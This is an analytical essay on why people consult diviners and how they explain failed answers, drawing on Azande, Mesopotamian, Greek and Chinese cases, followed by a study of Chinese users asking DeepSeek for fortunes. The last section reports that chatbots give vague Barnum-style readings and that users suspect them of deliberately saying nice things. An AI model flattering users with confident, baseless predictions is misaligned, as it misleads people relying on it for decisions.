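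A fair coin is not always the best device. Suppose that hunters who find the herd make a kill 80% of the time in the open north but only 40% of the time in the wooded south. If they toss a fair coin and the herd stays in the south, they succeed on 20% of their hunts. If they go north only one time in three, they succeed on about 27% wherever the herd is. So the benefit depends on the odds as well as on unpredictability, and there is no reason to expect the cracks in a bone to give the right odds.

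Moore's explanation also requires the hunters to follow a reading that doesn't depend on what they already think. A practised hunter looking at a tangle of cracks could easily see the valley he had in mind, and his choice would then be no more random than before. The Field Museum's *shoulder blade*, a catalogue entry for one such bone, mentions that the anthropologist Adrian Tanner offered a different interpretation of these oracles in 1979. It also says that the Montagnais of Lake St John, one of the peoples Moore had in view, consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters. These other uses are a serious difficulty for Moore's explanation. Randomness might help a hunter because caribou could learn to predict him, but it offers no similar advantage against an illness, which doesn't learn.

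Even if the bone did improve hunting, that would not explain why a hunter obeyed it. Nautilus reports that Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, thinks the benefit may depend on people mistakenly believing that the bone predicts something. He thinks people who understood that it doesn't would probably give up the ritual and go back to their own intuitions, which could serve them worse.

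### A choice that nobody has to defend

George Park's *Divination and Its Social Contexts* (1963) is about whether other people will accept a decision, however good or bad it is. One of his examples is the choice of a house site, which determines whether a man stays among his kin or moves away. His brothers may take it as an insult if he says he wants to leave, but if a diviner finds that the site near them is unlucky, he can go without having rejected anyone. Park argued that the diviner legitimizes a rearrangement of the group that would otherwise be hard to justify.

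According to the anthropologist Victor Turner, diviners among the Ndembu of what is now Zambia drew out clues about tensions in the group from clients' responses, and worked towards a verdict that most of those present could accept. Unlike Moore's hunters, who benefit only if nobody steers the result, these diviners succeeded by steering it well. A truly random verdict might have named someone whose guilt the group would never accept.

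Verdicts can also create conflict. Hong quotes a description of the Shona of Zimbabwe, among whom a diviner could find a married woman guilty of causing an illness or a death. She could demand a second diviner, but if he agreed with the first, her husband would send her back to her family and ask to dissolve the marriage. Park could reply that divination made this rearrangement legitimate too, since he did not claim that everyone would be content with it. Private consultations are harder for him to explain, because a man who asks in secret whether a trip will go well has no audience to persuade.

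Park also doesn't explain why the family accepts the diviner's verdict, only what they gain once they do. The verdict can excuse the man who moves away only if his brothers take it as more than the opinion of someone he has paid.

### Meaning without a speaker

The linguist John Du Bois used divination to challenge a common theory of meaning in *Meaning without intention*, an essay first published in 1987 and reprinted in 1993. The theory, which philosophers associate with H. P. Grice and John Searle, holds that the meaning of an utterance depends on what the speaker intends to convey. At the poison oracle, the questioner states both possible answers but doesn't choose between them. When a fowl dies and everyone present understands that X is guilty, the death has determined the answer, although the bird didn't intend to convey anything.

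Du Bois concluded that an utterance can mean something no speaker intended, and he saw a social use in this. Someone who accuses a neighbour has to answer for the accusation, but if a random process selects it, no one present is its author, and the people who pass it on are only reporting what happened.

A defender of the older theory can reply that intentions are still involved. The questioner meant something when he stated the terms. In Ifá, a Yoruba method in which a random throw selects from a large body of memorised verses, somebody composed the verses, and the client or the diviner decides how they apply. So the procedure may remove human intention only from the selection. Many clients also believe, as the apostles did, that a god or spirit intends the answer.

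Even with that step, the theory explains only how an outcome can carry a message. A coin can select the sentence "X is guilty" just as a chicken can, but most people would understand the coin's sentence without believing it.

### Why an impersonal answer seems more trustworthy

*Why divination?* (2020), by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, tries to explain why divination persuades people. He argues that diviners often show openly that their verdicts do not come from them, which he calls ostensive detachment. Listeners normally consider whether a speaker has something to gain. If a child falls ill in a small village and a man blames his neighbour, people will remember that the two have quarrelled over land. They have no such reason to discount a verdict that depends on whether a poisoned bird lives or dies.

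Boyer argues that this matters most when an answer will be worse for some people than for others. People may each suspect someone different, but they can all accept a verdict from outside the quarrel without openly taking sides. In his essay *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, he argues similarly that politicians present "the science" as an impersonal authority to shift responsibility and avoid conflict. Mercier and Boyer, in *Truth-making institutions*, extend the theory to oaths, ordeals and judicial torture. They base it partly on epistemic vigilance, the mental processes people use to evaluate what others tell them.

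An answer can be detached without being random. At Delphi the Pythia spoke, but the words were supposed to be Apollo's. A random device makes the detachment easier to see, because onlookers can watch the fowl or the lot. At Delphi they had to trust that the priestess was not speaking for someone other than Apollo. Some clients also choose diviners for their detachment. Hong reports that the Chagga-Rombo of Kilimanjaro prefer diviners from other villages, and that the Gisu of Uganda consult distant ones who won't have heard the local gossip.

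The theory's main weakness is that an impartial source can still be uninformed. A coin has no stake in whether X committed adultery, but how it lands doesn't depend on whether X did. Hong notes that people want a source of information to be competent as well as well-meaning. Detachment addresses the suspicion that somebody has slanted the answer, but clients still need some reason to think that the dead bird or the grid of seeds is connected with the truth.

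Hong finds such reasons in clients' existing beliefs about the world. If gods know hidden things and can communicate, it makes sense to ask them, and to give them something in return. Other methods involve no god but assume that everything in the universe is connected. According to an ancient Babylonian manual for diviners, signs in the sky and on earth correspond because sky and earth are related. To someone who thinks this way, the fall of the seeds and the course of an illness can be connected, so one may well reveal the other.

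### Clients who want to know the truth

In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) accept clients' stated reasons for consulting diviners. They argue that people do so mainly because they want accurate information and believe the method often supplies it. They call divination an epistemic technology, meaning a tool for finding things out.

Part of their evidence comes from four months of fieldwork among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples of south-western China. A villager might ask where to find his lost cattle, or which spirit was making him ill so that he could offer it the right animal. Of the 76 villagers interviewed, 96% thought that some diviners were better than others. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults what percentage of the time divination or magic worked, the average answer was 64%, and only 9% said that it never worked. The question did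 not separate divination from magic, and the Chinese word for the two together also means "superstition", which may have encouraged sceptical answers. The figures suggest that most of these people trusted divination to a degree, as they might trust a doctor who is sometimes wrong.

If a method does no better than chance, experience ought to weaken that trust. Hong and Henrich built a computer simulation to show how it could survive. Each simulated person keeps a running balance of evidence, with α for the favourable part and β for the unfavourable part, and estimates the method's success rate as

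$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

A person who starts with one unit each for success and failure estimates a 50% chance of success. After two successes and eight failures, the balance is 3 to 9 and the estimate falls to 25%. People in the simulation learn from their own consultations, from what others tell them and from what they see others do.

People may hear a biased sample of results from others. If a method succeeds in 10 cases out of 100 and people keep quiet about 60% of the failures, their neighbours hear of 10 successes and 36 failures, an apparent success rate of 22%. Hong cites historical evidence that people are more likely to pass on stories of success. In Chinese texts ranging from oracle bone inscriptions to local histories, he and a colleague found that about 90% of the recorded predictions of an unborn child's sex were right, although guessing would be right about half the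 time.

Watching others can also mislead people. In the simulation, a person consults a diviner when their estimated chance of success multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost. If a cure is worth ten times the combined price of the diviner's fee and a chicken, anyone who puts the chance above 10% will pay. An onlooker sees only the payment and may take it as a sign of firm belief. If this raises the onlooker's own estimate enough that they visit the diviner too, their visit adds to the misleading evidence the next onlooker sees.

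The starting balance also affects the final estimate. With a true success rate of 10%, the average estimate settled at 11% when people began with one unit of favourable evidence and at 34% when they began with twenty. Each generation in the simulation starts from the same balance, so the experience of earlier generations doesn't reduce it. The simulation shows that these processes could sustain an exaggerated belief, but not how much each contributed in any real society.

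Hong and Henrich also argue, against Boyer, that people need not have an inborn tendency to find divination convincing, because what they learn from others can outweigh their intuitions. This doesn't refute Boyer's theory, since people could still trust a method more when they can see that the diviner doesn't control the answer.

Martin Holbraad, an anthropologist who has studied divination in Cuba, raises a more basic objection. In a passage that Hong quotes, he remarks that if divination is a technique for gaining information, it is "an astonishingly bad one". He thinks it must therefore be something else, and in his account a verdict changes the client's situation rather than describing it. For example, someone who learns that a god has a claim on them may from then on live as a person with that obligation.

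Hong replies that a method can be bad without its users realising it. Physicians and patients relied on bloodletting for centuries, although it did little good and often did harm. This answers the argument that nobody could sincerely use so poor a method, but it doesn't show that every verdict is meant to describe something. A villager can check a diviner's answer about where his cattle are by looking there. A person who is told of an obligation to a god has no comparable test, and Holbraad's account is more plausible in that case. The interviews in China are good evidence about the Yi and the Wa but can't establish what clients in Cuba are doing.

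### Do the social and emotional effects depend on belief?

For much of the past century, anthropologists explained divination mainly by its effects. Some, including Park and Turner, stressed its effects on the group, while others stressed emotion. Bronisław Malinowski, writing about magic in general, argued that people turn to it when their practical knowledge runs out, and that it preserves their confidence in danger. Scholars have also compared consultations with psychological counselling. On accounts like these, divination can be worthwhile even if it never produces a true answer, and whether clients believe in it may seem secondary.

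Hong and Henrich argue that many of divination's effects would disappear if people didn't believe in it. A Greek general who announced good omens before a battle could raise his soldiers' spirits only if they thought the entrails of a sacrificed animal carried a message from the gods. The same announcement would bewilder a modern army. The emotional effects seem to work the same way. People are relieved to hear that a particular spirit caused an illness and will accept a chicken as a sacrifice if they think the diviner can tell. Explaining divination by comfort or morale therefore assumes the belief that needs explaining.

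Hong describes a case from China in 7 BCE, when somebody reported that Mars had come close to the star Antares. This was a terrible omen for a ruler, and the emperor forced his chancellor to take the blame and kill himself. Modern calculations show that no such approach happened that year. The omen was probably a political weapon, but it could only work because some people at court took omens seriously.

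Clients' behaviour also suggests that they want more than comfort or agreement. Greek and Chinese generals repeated their divinations even after a favourable result, which makes little sense if they only wanted to raise morale. Hong also retells the case of a Gisu schoolboy who went to a diviner about an illness. The diviner suggested ancestral powers, then ghosts, then witchcraft, and ran through a list of women's names. The boy denied everything, although saying yes would have given him reassurance or a shared story. He later admitted that he did suspect witchcraft and that one of the names was a real possibility, but he had wanted the diviner to find it without his help.

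The argument from belief has limits, because a person can use an omen without believing in it. In eighteenth-century China, the Yongzheng Emperor was accused of usurping the throne. When the muddy Yellow River ran unusually clear, he presented it as a sign of his dead father's approval. Nobody knows whether he believed this himself, but he needed only an audience that might be convinced. Even people in that audience could have gone along because they expected others to believe it.

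Some effects of divination require no belief in hidden knowledge. Two brothers who can't agree on a house site could toss a coin and both accept the result because the toss favours neither of them. A hunter who had read Moore could roll dice to choose a valley while knowing that dice predict nothing. The brothers rely on the coin being fair, and the hunter relies on the dice being unpredictable. But few people would accept a coin toss as proof of adultery, however fair the coin. The more an answer is presented as a fact, the more its social effect depends on people thinking that the method can discover facts.

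The social effects of divination matter even when people sincerely believe in it. A villager may consult a diviner only to learn what caused an illness, while the community keeps the practice partly because it ends quarrels. Hong accepts that divination has such effects and objects only to explanations that leave out what the participants think they are doing. But to show that a practice persists because it benefits the group, researchers would need to compare communities that have it with similar ones that don't. Case studies like Park's and Turner's can show that a verdict ended a quarrel, but not that divination would have died out if it didn't end quarrels.

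## What did diviners and clients do when answers failed or conflicted?

Sometimes a diviner predicted that a sick man would recover and the man died, or a client asked the same question twice and got opposite answers. People usually looked for something that had gone wrong on that occasion, and seldom concluded that divination didn't work. Many used procedures meant to catch such faults before anyone acted on the answer. Several of these procedures could catch a careless or dishonest diviner, but few could have shown that an honest, careful diviner knew nothing.

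### Blaming the poison

The Azande had several explanations for why the poison oracle might give a wrong answer. Evans-Pritchard called them secondary elaborations, meaning explanations that people add to a belief to account for its failures. Hong (2025) quotes his list of eight in *When Rituals Fail*. Someone might have gathered the wrong kind of creeper for the poison, kept the poison too long, broken a taboo or followed the wrong procedure. The cause might also be witchcraft, sorcery, angry ghosts or the angry owners of the forest where the creeper grew.

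People could test some of these explanations. The Azande tried out new poison before relying on it, according to passages from Evans-Pritchard quoted in *Oracles* (Leeson 2014). If it killed every bird, they called it "foolish". If about four medium-sized birds in a row survived, they stopped and later threw the poison away. Another chicken was a fair test of whether the poison was weak, since weak poison should spare the next bird too, but it could not show in the same way whether a ghost was angry. Evans-Pritchard noticed that such excuses could even strengthen belief in the oracle, because an oracle that errs only when witchcraft interferes must be accurate the rest of the time.

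The Trobriand Islanders of Melanesia, whom Malinowski studied, similarly blamed failed magic on a forgotten word, a careless performance or somebody's counter-magic. *Enjoying your cultural cheesecake* (2017) argues that complicated rituals withstand failure better than simple ones because more steps could have gone wrong. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese users of chatbot fortune-telling often blame the prompt or a miscalculated birth chart.

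### When is an excuse reasonable?

If a kitchen thermometer reads 60°C in boiling water, a sensible cook blames the thermometer, because the evidence for water's boiling point is much stronger than the evidence that this thermometer works. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) argues that explaining away a failure can be rational for this sort of reason. A prediction depends on a main belief and on assumptions about the conditions, and when it fails, a reasonable person puts most of the blame on whatever they were least sure of. Hong applies this argument to ritual.

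Hong uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to show how much of the blame still falls on the main belief:

$$P(h\mid d)=P(h)\times\frac{1-P(a\mid h)}{1-P(a\mid h)\,P(h)}$$

Here *h* is the belief that the method works, *a* is the assumption that conditions were right this time, and *d* is the failure, which means *h* and *a* can't both be true. Suppose a client is 95% sure the oracle works and thinks conditions are right 60% of the time. After one failure, the client should be about 88% sure. A client who thinks conditions are right 90% of the time can less easily blame the conditions, and should drop to about 66%. A long list of things that can spoil the poison therefore protects belief in the oracle, because it makes good conditions seem rare.

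The protection is never complete, since the fraction is always below one. Three more failures in a row would lower the first client's confidence to about 75%, 55% and then 33%. But a worthless oracle that answers yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, and each success restores some confidence. If a working oracle merely guesses when conditions are bad, five successes and five failures would leave this client about 67% sure that the oracle works. So excuses can slow the loss of faith, but in this example they can't prevent it if clients learn of failures as readily as successes.

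The formula also doesn't show whether the client was right to start at 95%. Someone can reason correctly from a belief they had little reason to hold. The client also has to use the same estimate of how often conditions go wrong, whichever answer comes. A man who suspects a broken taboo only when the oracle clears his enemy is protecting what he wants to believe.

Hong thinks that most failures leave a little private doubt. He cites the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who performed healing rituals with public confidence but privately wondered whether they were working. Some communities beat or killed rainmakers who failed. Many of William Miller's American followers left his movement in the 1840s when the world didn't end on the day they expected. These cases show that failure mattered, but most are more dramatic than a wrong answer about an illness. Hong predicts that ordinary failures reduce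 confidence slightly and gradually, and he suggests that experiments could test this.

Even people with doubts might keep consulting diviners because refusing might bring disapproval. Hong argues that without written records of failures, one person's doubts rarely combined with another's.

### A second bird

The Azande could check a verdict by poisoning a second bird, with the meanings of death and survival reversed. Leeson treats the second bird as a standard part of every consultation, but *Witchcraft, Relativism and the Problem of the Criterion* (Sankey, 2009) mentions it only for certain cases, such as legal matters, which would mean that many everyday verdicts depended on one bird.

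Evans-Pritchard watched 49 tests, in which 22 birds died and 27 lived. If every bird had a 22 in 49 chance of dying, whatever the question, a pair of tests would contradict itself about half the time. Doctors would stop using a blood test that contradicted itself that often, but the Azande could blame the strength of the poison. A contradiction exposed a bad batch or dose, but a consistent pair was no evidence that the verdict was true, because chance alone would produce one about half the time.

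The Azande had better protection against cheating. The audience sat a few feet away and largely directed the operator. Evans-Pritchard saw birds die when the operator would have benefited from their survival, and the reverse.

Clients could also take a disputed verdict to a higher authority. *Spiders In and Out of Court* points out that appeals ended with the king's oracle, which worked by poisoning chickens, as all the others did. The king's oracle was no better at finding the facts, but an appeal could correct a local operator's mistake and settle which of two conflicting answers people had to obey.

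Leeson, an economist, argues that the second bird was useful for a different reason. He models two neighbours who have offended each other and must each decide whether to apologise. Suppose that getting an apology without giving one is worth 2 to a neighbour, apologising to someone who doesn't is worth 0, and a mutual apology is worth 1 to each. If both refuse, the quarrel grows and each loses 1. If they can't coordinate and both behave alike, the stable outcome is for each to refuse half the time, which gives each 0.5 on average. If an oracle is equally likely to pick either of them to apologise, each averages 1 and they never both refuse. The reversal is useful because it keeps the odds even, so neither neighbour does better by ignoring the oracle.

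On this theory, the check works even though it can't detect a false verdict. Leeson supports the theory with Evans-Pritchard's descriptions, which suggest that an accused neighbour usually apologised. He has no figures on how many quarrels ended in an apology, or how many began because of a consultation. Like other social explanations of divination, his model works only if people believe in the method.

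### Checking one sheep with another

Diviners in Mesopotamia, now mostly Iraq, read answers in the organs of a sacrificed sheep. Many of their questions survive from the Assyrian court of the seventh century BCE. A diviner might ask the sun god Shamash whether an enemy would capture a certain city within a stated period. He killed the sheep, examined its liver and other organs, and weighed the favourable signs against the unfavourable ones. Some reports record that diviners checked the result with a second sheep, and sometimes a third.

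The deadline made these answers easier to prove wrong than a verdict about witchcraft, because by then the city had either fallen or it hadn't. The diviner also asked the god to disregard a list of faults that might spoil the reading, such as a blemish on the sheep, an unclean person having touched it, or the diviner wearing dirty clothes or stumbling over his words. In principle this ruled out some of the excuses the Azande made afterwards. It may also have reassured a nervous diviner that a small slip would not matter.

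How much a second sheep adds depends on how accurate each reading is. Suppose each reading is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent. Two readings will agree in 58% of cases, and when they agree they will be right about 84% of the time. If each reading is right only half the time, two will still agree in half of all cases, and their agreement will feel just as reassuring, but the answer will be no better than a guess.

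The chance of a favourable answer also depends on whether the diviner repeats every reading or only the unwelcome ones. If favourable and unfavourable readings are equally likely, always taking the majority of three gives a favourable answer half the time. A diviner who may kill up to three sheep and stops at the first favourable reading will get one 87.5% of the time.

Mesopotamians also checked one method of divination against another. At Mari, a city on the Euphrates, officials of the eighteenth century BCE wrote to the king about people who had received messages from gods. They sometimes enclosed a lock of the prophet's hair and a piece of the hem of their clothing, so that a diviner could ask about the message by examining a sheep's entrails. This could stop the king from acting on one excitable person's word, but nobody had established that reading entrails was more reliable than prophecy.

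### Sennacherib keeps his diviners apart

Diviners who talk to each other can agree without being right. In an Assyrian text, King Sennacherib (reigned 705–681 BCE) takes a precaution against this. His father, Sargon II, had died in battle and was never buried at home, and Sennacherib wants to know what sin had caused this. He divides his diviners into groups that can't confer and has them read the entrails. They all agree that Sargon had offended the gods.

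Putting the groups in different rooms removes one explanation for their agreement, but others remain. Three groups that guessed the answer to a yes-or-no question would agree one time in four. They might also all know which answer the king hoped for, or have learned to read an ambiguous liver the same way.

The episode may never have happened. The tablet is damaged, and scholars often date the text to the reign of Sennacherib's son Esarhaddon. Esarhaddon was rebuilding Babylon, which Sennacherib had destroyed, so a story in which his father learned that Sargon had neglected Babylonia's gods was useful to him. The text is weak evidence of what Sennacherib did, but better evidence that people at the Assyrian court knew diviners might collude and expected a verdict to be more convincing if they couldn't.

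### Croesus sets a question he can mark

Herodotus describes a more demanding test. Before deciding whether to attack Persia, Croesus of Lydia sends messengers to seven oracles, six in the Greek world and one in Libya. Each messenger is to wait until the hundredth day after leaving and then ask what Croesus is doing at that moment. On that day Croesus boils a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot, which he has chosen because nobody would guess it. The oracle at Delphi describes the smell. Croesus decides that one other oracle, that of the hero Amphiaraus, has also passed, although Herodotus could not find out what it answered.

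Croesus's test compared the oracles' answers with a fact that he knew and they should not have known, which a second chicken or a second sheep could not do. In the story, the test eliminates five of the seven oracles. It still doesn't justify trusting the other two about the war, because knowing what is in a king's pot is different from knowing who will win a war. The test question also had one clear answer, but Croesus didn't hold the reply about the war to that standard. That reply, that a great empire would fall, would suit either outcome.

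When Croesus has lost his kingdom and complains to Delphi, the priestess replies that he should have asked again to find out whose empire the god meant. Her reply is also a secondary elaboration, because she blames the client's reading and maintains that the oracle was correct.

Herodotus wrote about a century after Croesus's fall, and historians doubt that the test took place. Delphi had good reason to repeat a story in which it beat its rivals. In the *Cyropaedia*, Xenophon's largely fictional fourth-century BCE life of the Persian king Cyrus, Croesus regrets the test and says that even a decent man dislikes being doubted, let alone a god. Anyone who shared that view had a religious reason not to test an oracle.

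Hong and Henrich's *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination* describes sceptical clients among the Nuosu of south-western China, and diviners who try to show that they are honest. Xenophon did something similar as a commander in 400 BCE, by his own account in the *Anabasis*. His hungry army was on the Black Sea coast, waiting for favourable sacrifices before it moved, and some soldiers suspected him of bribing the seer. He invited anyone who wished to watch the next sacrifice, including any seers in the ranks. He tried up to three animals at a time, but the signs stayed bad for days. Letting people watch could expose a bribed seer, but it could not test whether an animal's liver showed when to march.

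### Agesipolis asks the father, then the son

In about 388 BCE the Spartan king Agesipolis was preparing to invade Argos. The Argives would announce a sacred truce whenever a Spartan army approached, whether or not its festival was due. Breaking a real truce would offend the gods. Xenophon writes in his *Hellenica* that Agesipolis asked the oracle of Zeus at Olympia whether he could piously refuse a truce claimed at the wrong time. The god indicated that he could refuse one claimed unjustly. Agesipolis then went to Delphi and asked Apollo, the son of Zeus, whether he agreed with his father about the truce. Apollo said that he did.

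Olympia and Delphi gave Agesipolis the same answer, but Delphi could hardly have given another. Sennacherib's diviners supposedly didn't know one another's findings, whereas Agesipolis told Delphi that Zeus had already answered, so Apollo would have had to contradict his father to refuse. Neither god ruled on the practical dispute over whether the Argives had moved their calendar. Agesipolis had put his own version of that into his question at Olympia.

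Olympia had already given him the answer he wanted, so he was not trying to escape a bad one. He may have been anxious to avoid sacrilege, or he may have wanted something to tell the Argives and his own troops. When the Argive heralds came to claim the truce, he replied that the gods thought their claim unjust.

The rest of the campaign suggests that Agesipolis took signs seriously but interpreted them with some freedom. An earthquake struck on the first evening in Argive territory, and many of the soldiers expected to go home, as an earlier Spartan king had done. Agesipolis said that an earthquake before the invasion would have been a warning, but one that came afterwards was encouragement. When lightning later killed some of his men and a sacrificed animal's liver was missing a lobe, he withdrew.

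Xenophon was a contemporary with close Spartan connections who lived near Olympia, so the evidence for the campaign is fairly secure. The clever question at Delphi is less certain, because Plutarch, writing centuries later, attributes it to another Spartan king, Agesilaus, before a different war and after a visit to a different oracle of Zeus. People may have told a good story about whichever king suited it.

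Other clients did reject an unwelcome answer. Herodotus says that Athenian envoys went to Delphi before the Persian invasion of 480 BCE, and the priestess told them to flee to the ends of the earth. They went back as suppliants on a local man's advice, asked for a better answer and threatened to stay in the shrine until they died. The second answer promised that a "wooden wall" would survive. Themistocles persuaded the Athenians that this meant their ships, and they won at Salamis. Herodotus wrote decades after the victory, and the second answer names Salamis, so someone may have revised it after the battle. If the story is broadly true, the threat makes the second answer suspect, because the priestess had learned nothing new about the Persians since the first answer, only that her clients refused to accept it.

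A client can also get the answer he wants by asking a narrower question. Xenophon admits doing this. When a friend invited him to join an expedition in Asia, Socrates advised him to ask Delphi whether to go. Xenophon instead asked which gods he should sacrifice to in order to travel well and return safely, and Apollo named some. Socrates scolded him for deciding for himself whether to go.

### Rules against asking again

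Chinese rulers could also choose between methods when their answers conflicted. In the *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle from around the fourth century BCE, Duke Xian of Jin wants to make Li Ji his principal wife. Diviners using a turtle shell find this unlucky, while those using yarrow stalks find it lucky, and the duke decides to follow the stalks. A diviner objects that the shell is more reliable, but the duke goes ahead. Li Ji later brings about the death of the duke's heir. The compilers knew how the marriage had turned out and may have shaped the account of the consultation to teach a lesson.

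Rules in other early Chinese texts would have restricted him. The *Book of Documents* recommends that when three people interpret a divination, the ruler should follow the two who agree. The *Book of Rites* limits divination to three attempts and advises against using stalks and shell one after the other. A majority rule fixed beforehand makes it harder to pick a favourite answer, while still letting everyone see that the answers differ.

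The *Yijing*, or *Book of Changes*, is a divination manual built around 64 six-line figures called hexagrams. In the text for the fourth, *Meng* (roughly "youthful ignorance"), a speaker answers an inexperienced person who consults once, but considers a second and third attempt disrespectful and doesn't answer them. Later readers often took the speaker to be a teacher with a tiresome pupil, so the passage may be about manners as much as divination. It also doesn't prove that people stopped after one attempt. Some centuries earlier, diviners for the Shang kings had regularly put the same question several times to heated bones and shells, often in both a positive and a negative form.

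The warning would have stopped the Athenians from asking for a kinder prophecy, but it would have stopped Croesus too from asking the sensible question of whose empire would fall. The warning also protects the method, because the text describes repeated asking as disrespectful, and a client who got conflicting answers could blame their own disrespect. A client who obeyed the warning would never find out how often a second cast gives a different hexagram, which is 63 times out of 64 under the later casting methods, where all 64 are equally likely.

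## What do people do when they use chatbots for fortune-telling?

In early 2025 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became very popular, and people on the social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) began posting instructions for getting it to tell fortunes. Li and colleagues collected 232 of these posts and 23,340 comments, published up to 10 April 2025, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. They found the posts by searching for DeepSeek together with *xuanxue*, once the name of a school of philosophy and now internet slang for anything mystical. The slang helps people get past platform filters, which often flag plainer words for fortune-telling as superstition.

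### What people ask, and why they ask a chatbot

A language model sorted the posts and comments by topic. The largest group, 6,307, concerned general readings of a person's fate. Another 3,411 were about love and marriage, 3,195 about jobs, studies and exams, 1,470 about video games, and 910 about health, pregnancy and periods. A further 5,763 were short remarks or digressions. Many of the gamers were about to pay for a random draw that might win them a rare item, and wanted to know the exact minute to make it. Other people asked where they had left their earphones or what had become of a dead pet.

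Some interviewees had tried it out of curiosity, because it was free and kept appearing in their feeds, and others because they were anxious about something in particular. Several preferred the chatbot because a human diviner might find their question silly. One woman said she would never ask a fortune-teller which celebrity to follow, and a man pointed out that a diviner has to be paid or owed a favour. A student preparing for an entrance exam said the readings made her less anxious even though she didn't believe them. Her account doesn't fit well with Hong and Henrich's argument that divination comforts only people who believe in it.

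Users also taught each other how to write prompts, the text they type into the chatbot. On most topics, users asked for a prompt ("Begging for the prompt, baby") or offered one in 10% to 25% of posts and comments. When someone complained of vague lottery predictions, another user advised them to keep correcting DeepSeek until the results improved. These users picked the method, wrote the instructions and revised them if they disliked the result, whereas clients of a traditional diviner seldom choose the procedure.

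### How a reading comes to seem accurate

In a typical prompt, the user tells DeepSeek that it is a top master of Bazi and gives their sex, birthplace and time of birth. Bazi, or Four Pillars, is a traditional Chinese system that converts the year, month, day and hour of birth into a chart, from which a diviner reads a person's character and fortune. Some users add other systems. One asked for a reading that combined Bazi, tarot, astrology and the *Yijing* to describe her past lives and the marks they had left on her body.

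Telling a model to play a fortune-telling master makes it more likely to write like one. The reply will probably use the right technical terms and sound confident, but the instruction adds no information about the user's future. The chart may also be wrong. It follows fixed calendar rules, so people who know the system can check it, and some complained that DeepSeek had got theirs wrong.

*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six recent models on multiple-choice questions about Bazi, where guessing would score 25%. On average, the models chose the expected answer for 62.5% of questions on constructing a chart and 37% of those on reading a career from one. These scores understate the models' accuracy, because the researchers had first removed 508 of the original 3,000 questions, nearly all of which every model had answered correctly. A language model also wrote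 the answer key. Even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with that key, not that a birth chart predicts anyone's career.

Once the chatbot has a chart, correct or not, it makes claims about the user, many of them general. *Would you be impressed*, a paper on using magicians' techniques in chatbots, gives the example "Recently, you have had to recover from a disappointment," which almost anyone could agree with. People tend to accept such general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, which is called the Barnum effect. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in 1949 by giving all his students the same personality sketch, supposedly written for each of them. On average, they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. In *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs in undergraduates*, psychology students gave a similar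 sketch more than 80 out of 100.

The effect also occurs when the supposed author is a computer. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) gave volunteers a sham personality test, then gave them all the same vague report, presented as an algorithm's analysis. Participants rated its accuracy 6.71 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. The algorithm then appeared to mark four of eight invented politicians as more than 90% compatible with the participant, and people were more willing to vote for those four. A group that saw no marks had no preference. Since both groups had read the report, the experiment doesn't show how much the report added to the influence of the marks. The participants also knew nothing about the politicians except their faces, whereas someone asking about a job or a marriage usually knows a lot about it.

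People are more likely to believe a prediction when it is encouraging. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would do as investors. Those who received encouraging predictions rated them 1.19 points more valid, on a seven-point scale, than those who received discouraging ones. Participants also rated predictions 0.66 points more valid when the researchers attributed them to AI rather than astrology. But people who trusted the astrological predictions tended to trust the AI ones as well.

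The user then compares the reading with their own life. This comparison is open to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. Suppose a reading makes 20 claims and six of them fit. If the user remembers all six but only four of the 14 that didn't fit, the reading will seem 60% accurate instead of 30%. One commenter was impressed that a DeepSeek reading correctly included their change of schools in fourth grade, and wondered whether this could be "just" big data. A lucky guess like that is memorable, and the same reading may have contained several wrong ones that the commenter forgot.

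One interviewee said her boyfriend, who was driving abroad, kept asking DeepSeek whether he had committed a traffic offence that day. He drew tarot cards, typed them in and asked for an interpretation. Some answers said he was fine, and others said the police had seen him but were too lazy to write a ticket. Both fit a day without a ticket, and most drivers don't get a ticket on most days. DeepSeek did sometimes predict a ticket, and the couple remembered its answers as almost always right, but they don't seem to have kept a record. A failed prediction is harder to explain away if it had a deadline. Another user wrote on 8 April that DeepSeek had predicted a job offer by the 7th and none had come.

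Some readings that seemed accurate may repeat what the chatbot had stored from earlier conversations, and nobody can tell from a comment whether they do. Li and colleagues inferred the Barnum effect and confirmation bias from how people justified their praise, and they recommend experiments to measure how much each contributes.

### Why the comments overstate belief

Of the posts and comments, 42.8% expressed belief in DeepSeek's accuracy, 17.8% expressed disbelief, and 39.5% did neither or were unclear. About 71% of those that took a side expressed belief, but this doesn't mean that 71% of people who try chatbot fortune-telling come to believe in it.

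People who have no interest in divination are unlikely to read these posts or comment on them. As with traditional divination, people pass on successes more readily than failures. If 10,000 people each receive a guess that has a 1% chance of being right, about 100 of them will see it come true, and their posts could fill a page of search results. Xiaohongshu's recommendation system then shows the most sensational posts to more people. The percentages are also shares of comments rather than people, so one enthusiast can be counted many times. Diviners advertising their own services added some bias in the other direction, because they often wrote that DeepSeek was useless.

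People can also enjoy a reading without trusting it. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,045 posts from the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Weibo. About 61% were positive about chatbot fortune-telling and only 6% were negative. But in a separate coding for credibility, only 28% of the posts expressed trust, while 36% were sceptical and 6% rejected the results outright. Posters commonly suspected that the chatbot was deliberately saying nice things.

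### Asking twice and asking another model

DeepSeek is free, so users can test it by asking the same question again in a new conversation. Many did, and some were disappointed. One wrote, "Not accurate, three tries, three different answers". Another was pleased that the first result resembled what a human diviner had said, but the second result was the exact opposite.

These users were right to take contradictory answers as a reason for doubt. If the same birth date leads to a good marriage in one conversation and a divorce in the next, at least one of the predictions is wrong, and the birth date can't have determined the answer. But they often doubted only the chatbot. When someone hesitated after getting two different results from the same Bazi details, the advice was to try again with GPT.

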